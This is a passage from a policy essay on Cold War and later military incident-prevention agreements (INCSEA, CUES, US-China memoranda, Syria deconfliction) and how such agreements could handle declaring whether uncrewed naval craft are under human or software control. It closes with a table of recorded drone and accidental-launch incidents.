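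The agreement also has no fixed minimum distances. The Soviet delegation wanted them, but the Americans objected. Article X required a committee to study the "practical workability" of such distances, and the two navies never adopted any. It is fairly easy to see why the Americans objected. A gap that is safe for two frigates at ten knots may be dangerous for a carrier recovering aircraft at thirty. Both navies also wanted to keep watching each other at close range, and a captain might treat a 500-metre limit as permission to come as close as 501 metres. Lacy (1991), in *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, argues more generally that drawing lines in the ocean helps the weaker navy at the expense of the stronger one, which was then the American navy.

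These objections are somewhat weaker for autonomous craft. A trained officer can interpret an instruction to keep "well clear," but conventional collision-avoidance software needs a number or a formula for calculating one. A navy that deploys such craft is therefore already choosing distances and would only have to decide whether to disclose them.

Article I of the 1972 agreement defines aircraft as "all military manned heavier-than-air and lighter-than-air craft, excluding space craft". The word "manned" excludes drones, which is why the Russian pilots who harassed the American Reaper in 2023 did not break the agreement. The definition of a warship likewise requires a crew under naval discipline. A naval auxiliary, however, is defined by the flag it is entitled to fly, so a navy might be able to bring an uncrewed boat under the rules as an auxiliary. *Naval Incident Management in Europe,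 East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) also presents the agreement as a response to "piloted vessels" manoeuvring at close quarters.

The two countries exchanged complaints through the naval attachés at their embassies in each other's capitals, and delegations met once a year to review the agreement. The first review led to a protocol, signed in May 1973, in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. The navies also developed a list of special signals. Both additions were made without renegotiating the original text, and a signal for human or autonomous control could be added the same way.

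### How far incidents fell

The most familiar figures come from Pedrozo, who writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo took them from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not explain what counted as an incident or who did the counting. An American tally would presumably consist of American complaints, which might have fallen because Soviet captains behaved better or because American captains stopped reporting minor cases.

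The figures also don't account for how often the fleets met. Suppose, for illustration, that they had 1,000 close encounters in the earlier year and 600 in the later one. Incidents would then have fallen from 10% of encounters to 6.7%, a drop of a third, compared with a 60% drop in the number of incidents. *Cold War at sea* describes several benign years after 1972, before changes in American policy and strategy brought the fleets into greater contact. Some of the early calm may therefore have come from the fleets meeting less often.

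Redden and Saunders report that incidents fell markedly in late 1968 and stayed low through 1969, before the 1972 agreement. American statements of concern were one of several reasons. Incidents rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held Okean 70, an exercise with over 200 vessels. If the navies signed the agreement near a peak, incidents would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, and a single before-and-after comparison cannot separate that fall from the effect of the rules.

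The war of October 1973 is better evidence that the 1972 agreement worked, because the two navies had frequent contact. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides in the Arab–Israeli war, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. Fear of a nuclear war could have produced the same restraint, although captains who feared war would still have needed to know how close they could safely come to the other side's ships.

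John Lehman, the navy secretary under Ronald Reagan, said in 1985 that the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early ...". Lehman had access to the navy's reports and was not enthusiastic about détente, the easing of relations in the 1970s. But he gave no figures, so his remark supports the claim that incidents fell, but not McVadon's numbers.

### The breaches of 1980 and 1988

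In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the American landing ship Harlan County was watching a Soviet anti-submarine exercise in the Barents Sea. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed that month. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, and that the chief of naval operations, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing the yearly review, which was due in Moscow on 12 May.

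M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponing the meeting because the Soviets could then claim that Washington had breached the agreement and that the two sides had to renegotiate it. The review was also the proper place to complain about violations. The American delegation went to Moscow two weeks later but declined the lavish outings of earlier years. This offended Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

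The worst breach was in the Black Sea in February 1988. The American cruiser Yorktown and destroyer Caron sailed through waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage that Moscow denied, as part of a programme that tested Soviet territorial claims. A different Soviet warship struck each of them, and two collisions in the same operation left little doubt that they were deliberate rather than the result of poor seamanship.

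Pedrozo lists the episode among the agreement's problems, but the agreement probably did not apply, because it covers the high seas and the American ships were passing through Soviet territorial waters. The dispute was about the law, so officers could not have settled it by discussing ship-handling. The two governments settled it in September 1989 with a joint interpretation of the rules on innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to cross territorial waters peacefully.

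As with the Reaper, a declaration of human control would have changed nothing in either case, because the Soviet captains wanted the Americans to know that their actions were deliberate. Shugart, citing the Soviet shouldering of the 1980s among other examples, concludes more generally that such measures help states that want to avoid a clash but do little to stop a state that wants to cause one.

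### Why the navies kept to the rules

The rules could work only if both governments wanted them. Redden and Saunders identify three reasons why they did: fear that an incident would escalate, the growing similarity of their surveillance, and détente. They think fear of escalation probably mattered most. By 1970 the fleets were large enough, and often close enough together, for one collision to draw in other ships before either government could intervene.

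Once both sides were running similar surveillance, each could retaliate against harassment by the other. In the 1950s the United States did most of the spying from ships and aircraft, so the Soviet Union had little to lose by harassing it. Once Soviet intelligence ships were working off both American coasts, those ships were just as exposed to harassment. Winkler adds that the Soviet merchant fleet was vulnerable too, and that the Soviet navy gained prestige at home from dealing with the Americans as an equal.

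During the talks, a Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that the Soviets had finally accepted their offer also because Soviet naval leaders worried that some of their young captains lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill for command. This is only one person's remark, but it is the closest parallel in the Cold War history to the problem of autonomous craft. Distant commanders could not be sure what the decision-maker on the spot would do, and they accepted rules partly to restrain their own side. A government that doubts its own software would have the same reason to sign an agreement.

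Once the agreement was in force, it seems to have helped that the yearly talks were private and professional. Naval officers could discuss a dangerous pass as a matter of seamanship, without either government having to win an argument in public. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success for arms control in the title of a 1985 article. *Cold War at sea* concludes that the talks changed the two navies' behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy did. Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also credits personal trust between the admirals. A year after an episode of lost luggage, Admiral Alekseyev's staff in Moscow checked their watches until Vice Admiral Weinel's bags arrived, after about four minutes.

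Lehman described in 1983 how the reviews worked. When a certain kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review, "and those practices stopped". The Soviets complained about the way American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Each side could check the result without inspectors by watching what the other's crews did the following year.

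Warmer relations in the 1970s or Soviet captains' growing experience could explain some of this without the agreement. The early 1980s partly test the first explanation. Relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and again after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The naval talks became the only direct contact between the two militaries, yet *Cold War at sea* reports that behaviour stayed correct and professional with small exceptions. Warmer relations therefore cannot have been the whole cause, but fear of escalation could have been, because it did not fade when relations worsened.

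Other militaries evidently found the model worth copying. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members with such agreements, including the United States. The yearly American–Russian review was still taking place in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Governments might keep such talks for diplomatic reasons even if they prevented few collisions, so this is modest evidence that the agreements work. Most likely, both sides already wanted restraint, and the agreement gave them a common standard and a place to complain. Nobody can say how many incidents were prevented by the agreement and how many by the restraint that already existed.

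### The agreement of 1989

In June 1989 the heads of the two armed forces signed a second agreement, on dangerous military activities, which took effect on 1 January 1990. It applies on land as well as at sea and in the air. The text, which the United Nations published as *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), names four dangers:

- entering the other side's territory by accident or because of circumstances beyond anyone's control
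- using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment
- hampering the other side's forces in a "Special Caution Area", a tense region that both sides have agreed to treat as one
- interfering with the other side's command and control networks in a way that could cause harm

American officials gave the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war as an example of a region that might need special caution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*. Officials on both sides told the newspaper that the pact covered only unintentional acts. It was not meant to prevent another shooting like that of the Korean airliner.

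The procedures require anyone planning to use a potentially harmful laser near the other side's forces to try to notify them. Anyone who thinks the other side is already using one must call at once, and the side called must investigate and stop if the laser could do harm. Aircraft talk to each other on 121.5 or 243.0 megahertz, and ships on 156.8. A ship and an aircraft begin on the aircraft frequencies and then move to a working channel. When aircraft come within sight of each other, their crews monitor one of the two aircraft frequencies. People without a common language use a table of set phrases, each paired with the action expected from the listener, such as investigating and ending whatever may be causing the interference. If radio fails, they use visual signals. More serious messages go through defence attachés, and a joint commission meets at least once a year.

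The 1989 agreement defines "aircraft" as any military aircraft except spacecraft, and "ship" as any warship or auxiliary, without mentioning a crew. These definitions include uncrewed craft, but most of the duties fall on "personnel". An operator ashore counts as personnel and could report that a drone was drifting across a border, if the operator knew. Once the control link is lost, though, nobody can steer the drone to where the other side wants it to land. The rule on accidental entry also refers to unintentional actions by personnel, which is a poor description of a programming fault that appears years after the code was written. Lawyers might have to treat such a fault as a circumstance beyond anyone's control.

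The clause on command networks is more directly useful. It defines interference as hampering the signals that control people and equipment, which would include jamming an uncrewed boat's link. If the jamming could make the boat crash, its owner may complain, and the other side must stop once it finds that it is responsible. Such a complaint implies that the boat needs its link, so it is an indirect declaration of remote control. The owner of an autonomous boat could make the same complaint just to stop the jamming, but the rival would have reason to doubt it if the boat had kept avoiding obstacles while jammed.

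An agreed statement attached to the 1989 agreement applies the procedures for accidental entry even if the other side does not know what caused the entry. A pilot who strays across the border is therefore entitled to peaceful treatment before anyone has explained what went wrong, though the state being entered must still judge whether the entry looks deliberate. This may be a better precedent than anything in the 1972 agreement for an uncrewed craft that has lost its link and cannot report why it strayed.

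The Soviet Union dissolved less than two years after the 1989 agreement took effect, so the Cold War rivals had little time to establish a track record under it. Its value as a precedent therefore lies in its drafting.

### What would carry over to control modes

The attaché channel and the yearly review would need the least change. Attachés could pass on control modes as they passed on complaints, and the review could catch lies that no captain could detect alone. Suppose a navy declares four software faults in a year, three of them close to a rival's ships, where its boats spend a tenth of their time. If faults were equally likely at any moment, the chance of at least three of the four happening there would be about 0.4%. The rival could then question the declarations without having inspected any boats.

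The navy might have an innocent explanation, since jamming and difficult manoeuvres near other ships could cause more faults, and a navy has little reason to report a fault that nobody saw. The comparison would be reliable only if both sides recorded faults everywhere, which they would probably resist. Still, Lehman's procedure also depended on patterns, and it was enough to change habits on both sides.

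An agreed code of signals would also carry over. A fixed definition reduces the risk that a captain misreads a signal lamp, though it would not ensure that the signal is truthful. In 1972 the signals mostly concerned actions that soon became visible, such as a carrier launching aircraft after signalling flight operations. A boat that signals "autonomous" may then behave just as a remotely operated boat would.

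An autonomous fleet might be easier to correct than a human one when a rival complains about how its craft move. The American navy had to persuade many pilots to change how they approached Soviet bombers, but a navy can install a new minimum distance on every autonomous boat of a type at once. Its rival can check the result on radar, as before.

Uncrewed vessels change who is in danger when rival forces meet. The men in the Tu-16 died in the manoeuvre they were using to pressure the Essex, and a captain who shouldered another ship endangered sailors on both. A navy that sends an uncrewed boat at a destroyer risks only the boat, while the destroyer's crew are still in danger. Declaring whether a human or software controls the boat does not correct this imbalance.

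Retaliation in kind could restore some of the incentive to agree, as it did when Soviet intelligence ships became as exposed as American ones. This precedent suggests that two navies would be more likely to agree once each had many uncrewed craft working near the other's fleet and wanted them left alone. They would probably start with rules on distances and mock attacks, which any officer can check from the bridge, and leave control modes to the yearly talks.

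## Later agreements in the Pacific, the Himalayas and Syria

China refused for years to sign anything like the 1972 agreement. It objected that such rules implied a rivalry like the one between Washington and Moscow, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. It has since accepted looser arrangements with the United States, and since the 1990s it has had rules with India for their border in the Himalayas. In 2015 the United States and Russia set up a telephone line to keep their aircraft apart over Syria. These cases resemble the situations uncrewed craft now face more closely than the Cold War does, because the governments often disagree about whose sea, land or airspace they are in. An American captain may believe the American ship is on the high seas while a Chinese captain believes it is trespassing, so they disagree about who should turn away.

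### Talks without rules

The American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998, according to the Institute of Regional Studies, a think tank in Islamabad. Its purpose, in the words of U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, was to "promote common understanding" of what each side's ships and aircraft did. It provided for meetings but contained no rules of conduct, so Chinese and American officers could discuss a dangerous pass but had no agreed rules to judge it by. The Soviet and American admirals had both meetings and rules, so an officer who complained at their yearly review could point to an article that the other side had broken.

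On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the island, where China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. Chinese officials said the American aircraft had swerved into the fighter, while American officials said the fighter pilot had flown too close, as he had before. People were flying both aircraft, so the dispute was about which aircraft had turned, and recordings of the two flight paths would have helped settle it more than any statement about who was in control.

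The consultation agreement was three years old by then and did not help in the first hours. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but they did not take his calls.

### The rules of 2014 and 2015

In August 2014 a Chinese fighter made a dangerous intercept of an American P-8 patrol aircraft. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, this pushed Washington to seek results before a summit that November. The two defence ministries then signed a memorandum on the safety of encounters in the air and at sea, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014). Its preamble refers to rules that both governments had already accepted, including the regulations for preventing collisions. A companion text, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military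 Activities* (2014), covers notifying the other side of large operations.

Zhou Bo, a fellow of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, described the memorandum as the first confidence-building measure the two militaries had concluded (*A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, 2015). He also valued it for treating the two militaries as equals, although China's was much weaker. The Soviet navy had liked the 1972 agreement for the same reason. Equality matters less to a government once it feels strong, so this motive may weaken as the Chinese fleet grows.

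The ministries added rules for aircraft in September 2015. The supplement that contains them, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015), cites a clause that lets the two sides add annexes by mutual consent. They used the clause to add the air rules as a third annex, and could use it again to add a fourth on uncrewed craft or control modes without a separate agreement.

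The modest air rules ask aircrew to keep a safe distance, communicate clearly and avoid rude language and "unfriendly physical gestures", according to The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*. Bonnie Glaser, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told reporters that the 2014 memorandum set out no consequence for breaking it, according to NDTV. The 1972 agreement had no penalties either, but the two navies expected to exchange complaints every year.

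### Two accounts of each near miss

On 30 September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer Decatur near a reef that China occupies in the South China Sea. The US Navy called the manoeuvre unsafe. China's defence ministry said the Decatur had entered waters near Chinese islands without permission and that the Chinese ship had identified it and warned it off. On 3 June 2023 another Chinese warship crossed the bow of the American destroyer Chung-Hoon in the Taiwan Strait, at about 150 yards. Chinese officials called the conduct lawful and professional. Li Shangfu, the defence minister, suggested at a conference in Singapore that weekend that such incidents would stop if foreign warships stayed away from China's neighbourhood.

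Shugart's CNAS report treats both passes as violations of the collision regulations that the 2014 memorandum should have prevented. The Chinese statements were mostly about whether the American ships should have been there, and did not rest on a different reading of the regulations. As in the Black Sea in 1988, officers could not settle this dispute by discussing seamanship, and a message declaring human or autonomous control would not have resolved it either.

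Joint Forces gives wider figures from the Pentagon, which found that Chinese aircraft made more risky intercepts in two years than in the previous decade, and said in 2024 that unsafe behaviour towards American forces had fallen over several months. Both are American counts, with the same weakness as the Cold War tallies. Officials also said that dangerous Chinese conduct towards the Philippines was continuing, so Chinese crews had probably not become more careful in general. Beijing had more likely decided to ease pressure on the United States.

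### Channels as a reward, risk as leverage

Communication between the two militaries was at its worst during the years of the risky intercepts. The Institute of Regional Studies dates the break in the maritime meetings from December 2021 to April 2024. In August 2022 China cancelled the next round, along with other military talks, to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Wei Fenghe, then China's defence minister, declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. The Chinese ministry said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Kurt Campbell, the White House coordinator for Asia, had said in 2021 that hotline calls to Beijing rang for hours in an empty room.

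War on the Rocks and Shugart's CNAS report offer the same explanation. American officials think a military channel is most useful when relations are worst, while Chinese officials seem to treat it as a reward for what they regard as less hostile behaviour. Chinese officials also try to discourage American operations near China by making them feel dangerous.

Some invented numbers show why that might be rational. Suppose a surveillance flight is worth 3 units to Washington, and one flight in a thousand ends in a collision that does 500 units of harm. Fighting follows 5% of collisions if the militaries can talk afterwards and 20% if nobody answers the telephone, and it does a further 20,000 units of harm. With a working line, the average harm per flight is (500 + 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 1.5 units, so the flight is worth making. Without one it is (500 + 4,000) ÷ 1,000 = 4.5 units, and Washington ought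 to cancel. A government that wants fewer flights can therefore gain by leaving the telephone unanswered, if it can bear its own share of the extra danger.

The same reasoning applies to declaring whether a human or software is in control. Foreign captains have another reason to keep away from a disputed reef if they don't know whether software is steering the boats around it, so a government that wants them to keep away has no motive to tell them.

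Another possible explanation for the silence of 2001 is that Chinese officers need approval from political leaders before they say anything in a crisis. That would explain unanswered calls in the first hours, but not the cancellation of routine meetings months in advance. The timing of the cancellations better fits the idea that Beijing treats talks as a reward. The maritime talks resumed in April 2024, a few months after a summit between Biden and Xi. American officials had already noticed a decline in unsafe behaviour by then, so Beijing may have eased the pressure and reopened the channel in a single political decision.

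The United States has also used military contact this way. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* records that Washington suspended contacts in 1989 after the killings around Tiananmen Square. During the Cold War, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy dropped the social outings but kept the yearly review. In 2022, however, China cancelled the equivalent meetings.

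Shugart gives a reason to doubt that Beijing wants the risk to grow very far. Chinese military doctrine puts great weight on "effective control" of a crisis, which includes avoiding accidental war. He thinks such a war could escalate quickly, because the fleet that strikes first with missiles has a large advantage, though he concedes that few major wars have begun with accidental clashes. A government may want foreign captains to worry about an accident without wanting one to happen, which is Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance." Both sides therefore have a use for an honest declaration once an accident has happened, even if one of them preferred ambiguity beforehand.

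### The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea

The widest of the Pacific arrangements is the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. The 21 members of the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a gathering of navies that meets every two years, agreed to it on 22 April 2014, having discussed it since 2000. In 2012 China was the only country to reject it, according to Le Mière's *Managing unplanned encounters at sea* (2014).

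The code mainly sets out how ships communicate. *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019) gives its English text with a Japanese translation. Ships call each other on the international distress frequency, 156.8 megahertz, speak English unless they agree otherwise, and use a shared list of signals with fixed meanings. A draft that Reuters obtained also gave meanings to green, yellow and red flares, according to gCaptain's *Pacific accord on maritime code could help prevent conflicts*. The code's rules on conduct are weaker than those of 1972. The American and Soviet navies had promised not to make mock attacks or shine lights on another ship's bridge, but under the code these are only things a "prudent commander might generally avoid".

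The code is not legally binding, and Vice Admiral Xu Hongmeng of the Chinese navy stressed at the signing that it was voluntary. Captains may exchange their position and intentions but do not have to, and the symposium will not judge disputes. Still, the American ship Fort Worth and a Chinese warship both followed the code when they met in the South China Sea in 2015, and American admiral Michelle Howard called it a success, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. Both captains presumably wanted an uneventful meeting, so the case shows that the signals work between willing crews.

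The code's limits on place and on who takes part matter more. Le Mière describes it as applying beyond territorial waters. The text has only the words "at sea", and officials have claimed that it applies whatever the territorial dispute. These two readings conflict in waters that one government regards as its own. The code also defines an unplanned encounter as a casual or unexpected meeting. A navy boat sent to shadow a destroyer meets it on purpose, so a lawyer could argue that the code does not apply to the encounters that cause the most trouble.

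The code does not cover coast guards or maritime militia, the fishing boats that some governments use for political ends. Ong-Webb, Koh and Miranda (2017), in *Incident Prevention and Mitigation in the Asia Pacific Littorals*, note that China's coast guard is the world's largest and often heavily armed. They propose extending the code to law-enforcement ships, in phases or all at once, depending on the political climate. In 2016 China and the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed to apply the code in the South China Sea, but only to naval vessels. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had promised in 2015 to work out norms for coast guards, but none existed six years later. Parameswaran, in *Where Is Singapore's New Underwater Naval Protocol?*, follows an attempt to extend the code underwater. Ong-Webb and colleagues say the code leaves out submarines, but its definition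 of a naval ship includes them. It has no procedure for submerged boats, whose crews do not want to answer the radio.

Two features of the code would suit declarations of control mode. The signal DESIG shows that the words after it are ordinary language, not a coded group. Without any amendment to the code, an officer could use it to tell a nearby ship that an uncrewed boat is steering itself. The code also lists what a captain should consider in choosing a safe distance, including how well the captain understands the other vessel's intentions. A captain who does not know what a boat is trying to do should stay farther away, but a believable message about control could make a closer pass reasonable.

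### Where uncrewed craft fall outside

The law of naval warfare defines a warship partly by the people on it. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of that law published by the ICRC, defines a warship as being under the command of a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew". The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a similar definition. Takeo Imura, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security, notes that anyone who wants to treat an uncrewed vessel as a warship must first show that it meets the convention's definition. The meanings of "ship" and "vessel" are also unsettled. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* contrasts the convention, which does not define "ship", with American law, which defines a vessel as any craft usable for transport on water.

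The 2014 memorandum's definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships, according to War on the Rocks. But its preamble says that the collision regulations apply to all vessels under either country's flag. The twelve-metre boat approaching the destroyer would then have to follow the ordinary collision rules, though the memorandum's other commitments would neither protect nor bind it.

| Text | Uncrewed boat | Uncrewed aircraft | Sensors and control links |
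|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 memorandum | Probably not a warship | Separate rules from 2015 | Protects people from lasers; no rule against blinding sensors or jamming |
| 2015 air supplement | Does not apply | Unclear; written for aircrew | No clear guidance |
| 2014 code | Not a warship, but may count as an auxiliary | Included by name | Discourages lasers that damage equipment; a victim of interference may ask the source to stop |

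The code's text does not clearly exclude uncrewed vessels, although War on the Rocks describes it, too, as doing so. The code covers naval auxiliaries, which it defines as vessels, other than warships, that a country's armed forces own or control and use for non-commercial purposes. The definition does not mention a crew, so an uncrewed patrol boat could fit, much as it might under the 1972 agreement. A navy that wanted this reading could announce that it would treat its own uncrewed boats as auxiliaries and expect others to do the same.

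The rules on interference leave a larger gap. The 2014 memorandum prohibits shining a laser into a pilot's eyes but apparently not dazzling a drone's camera, though the purpose is the same and the result may be worse. The code goes further by treating interference with command and control systems as a possible safety hazard, but the victim can only identify the source and ask it to stop. Even that requires someone to notice the interference, and the operators of a boat that has lost its link may learn of the jamming only when the boat returns.

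The memorandum also says that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. China seized an American underwater drone two years after signing the memorandum, which did not settle whether such a drone counted as a vessel.

Under the code, a ship that receives a radio call addressed to "unknown station" should reply with its call sign. An operator ashore can reply through an uncrewed boat's radio, if it has one and the link is fast enough. An autonomous boat can reply only if its makers have fitted software that speaks. By 2026 such software is not hard to fit, so a fluent reply in English no longer shows the destroyer's captain that a person is on the other end. The code gives the captain no way to ask whether a person or software is speaking.

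### A border without gunfire

India and China have never agreed on where their Himalayan border runs. They are separated by a Line of Actual Control, parts of which they also dispute, and since 1993 they have signed a series of agreements on how troops near it should behave. A 1996 agreement forbids either side to open fire within two kilometres of the line, and others limit the size of the forces each may keep there.

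On 15 June 2020 soldiers fought in the Galwan valley with fists, stones and clubs. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China acknowledged four deaths. Shugart's CNAS report concludes that the agreements did not stop a side that wanted a confrontation, but may have kept the death toll down because the troops did not use firearms. The second conclusion is plausible, since India alone lost dozens of soldiers when the two armies last fought with artillery, in 1967. But it depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the agreements, and officers on both sides may have held fire simply because they feared a war between nuclear powers.

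A ban on gunfire is easier to verify than a declared control mode, because everyone present can tell when somebody breaks it without knowing what the shooter intended. A similar ban would be easy to write for uncrewed craft. Software will follow a rule such as "never fire within two kilometres of this line" at least as strictly as a frightened soldier would, as long as its navigation is accurate.

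Relations worsened after the clash, and in September 2020 the two armies accused each other of firing warning shots, the first gunfire there in 45 years. Shugart reports that some Indians came to regard the agreements as nearly meaningless, and warns that when one side breaks one measure, both may lose faith in the rest. In October 2024 the governments agreed on patrols at the last two points of confrontation, which eased the standoff but did not repair the older agreements. If a state includes declarations of control mode in a larger package of rules, its rival could likewise stop believing them because of a quarrel over something else, even if every declaration had been true.

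### The line over Syria

Russian aircraft began bombing in Syria at the end of September 2015, in airspace that an American-led coalition was already using. Within three weeks the American and Russian defence ministries signed a memorandum on air safety, announced in the Pentagon's *U.S., Russia Sign Memorandum on Air Safety in Syria*. It gave aircrews safety procedures and radio frequencies and set up a telephone line between the two commands. At Russia's request, the governments have not published the text, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats drones differently from crewed aircraft.

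The line survived despite poor relations. In April 2017 American officers used it to warn the Russians before a missile strike on a Syrian air base. Moscow then announced that it was suspending the arrangement, much as Beijing did in 2022, but the two commands were soon talking again. This was most likely because both air forces flew over the same small country every day, and either could have lost a crew to a misunderstanding. Chinese and American forces meet less often, and mostly near China's coast.

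Messages sent over a military hotline can be delayed. In September 2016 coalition aircraft bombed Syrian government soldiers after mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. A Russian officer called to object, but the usual American contact was away from his desk, and the caller waited. American investigators found that 27 minutes passed before the message got through, and that the aircraft made 15 of their 37 strikes in that time. The destroyer's captain, with an uncrewed boat approaching, has twelve minutes, so a declaration sent between commands would have to reach the ship in less than half the time that call took.

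The line also carried one message that closely resembles a declaration of control. On 7 February 2018 several hundred pro-government fighters, many of them Russian mercenaries, attacked a position in eastern Syria where American troops were stationed. American officers asked their Russian counterparts whose men they were. The Russian command said they were not its people, and American aircraft and artillery then destroyed the force, as Defense Secretary James Mattis later told the Senate. The Russian answer may have been narrowly accurate, since a private company employed the men.

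This case suggests that disowning an action may not always calm a rival. A navy that blames software for a boat's approach is asking the other captain to hold back, but the captain could equally conclude that if no person ordered the approach, no government will mind much if the boat sinks. For an uncrewed boat, that may be an acceptable outcome, and better than having a captain hesitate because the attack might be policy. But a government that wants its boat back should say so in the same message, along with what it is doing to stop the boat.

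### Where talks stand at the end of 2026

The American and Chinese militaries are meeting regularly again. In May 2026 their officers met in Honolulu for what U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) described as a discussion between operators about unsafe encounters. The Chinese account, given in Jiang's *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (2026), describes the session as "candid and constructive". In September, The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties when Xi visits* (2026) reported that the two sides were discussing better channels ahead of Xi's trip to Washington.

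The United States and China held two more rounds of talks in November. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesman as saying the aim was to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, reviewed the year's conduct under the 2014 memorandum and exchanged ideas on topics for 2027. In the Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a Chinese expert says regular dialogue could reduce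 miscalculation, which is nearly the American view of what such channels are for.

The published accounts of the November meetings do not mention uncrewed craft, autonomy or control modes. The accounts are a few sentences long, and both governments leave out sensitive material, so the omission is weak evidence about what the officers discussed. The list of topics for 2027 is the obvious place to look for the subject, but neither side has published it.

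The United States and China have held separate talks on AI, with the first official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Their November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is still the main military result of these talks.

Governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the conference did not decide whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed five years of work towards a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The Geneva debate has mostly been about how much control people must keep over attacks to obey the laws of war. A rule on that would require a navy to keep a person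 in charge of certain decisions, but would not require it to tell a rival's captain during an encounter whether a person was in control.

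## Recorded incidents involving uncrewed craft and accidental launches

Governments have had to respond to rivals' uncrewed craft, and to stray missiles, without any agreed way of saying who or what was in control. For eight of these incidents, the table shows whether the other side knew the control mode, whether somebody intended the dangerous act, and whether a declaration would have changed the response. Two are missile launches, included because they produced the clearest messages blaming a machine.

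| Incident | Did the other side know the control mode? | Was the act deliberate? | Would a declaration have changed the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China takes an American underwater glider, 2016 | Not in detail, but the owner's ship was in sight | Yes | No |
| Iran shoots down an American surveillance drone, 2019 | Broadly | Yes, though Washington wondered who had ordered it | No |
| An Indian missile lands in Pakistan, 2022 | No, Pakistan had to infer it | No | It could have shortened the dangerous period |
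| Iran takes American sail drones, 2022 | Broadly | Yes | Probably not |
| A Russian fighter fires near a British aircraft, 2022 | Yes, people flew both aircraft | Disputed | Moscow blamed a fault and London accepted it |
| A Russian fighter hits an American Reaper, 2023 | Yes | The harassment was, the contact may not have been | No |
| Russian drones enter Poland, 2025 | No | Disputed | A message came, and Warsaw rejected the explanation |
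| American forces fire on Iranian boats around a sail drone, 2026 | Broadly | Yes | No |

The last column is the least certain, because it is a judgement about events that did not happen.

### Craft taken from the water

On 15 December 2016 the American survey ship Bowditch was collecting two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. It had recovered one when a Chinese navy ship took the other. According to Reuters' *Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone* (2016), the Bowditch was only 500 yards away, and the glider carried a notice in English saying that it was American property and should not be removed from the water. The Bowditch's crew radioed to demand the glider back. The Chinese ship acknowledged the call, but as it sailed off it said only that it was returning to normal operations.

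According to Fortune (2016), China's defence ministry said its ship had found "unidentified equipment" and checked it to ensure safe navigation. The Chinese navy handed the equipment, a glider, to an American destroyer four days later.

American descriptions of the glider's control mode differ. DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016) says it had just finished a "pre-programmed" survey route. Karlik's *U.S.-China Tensions and How Unmanned Military Craft Raise the Risk of War* describes such gliders as remotely piloted from an operations centre in Mississippi. Both can be true, since a glider follows its instructions underwater and can receive new ones when it surfaces. The Chinese crew did not need to know the control mode, because the glider's owners were on the radio asking for it back. This is the closest recorded case to a test of a marking on an uncrewed craft,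 and the marking did not stop a crew that wanted the glider.

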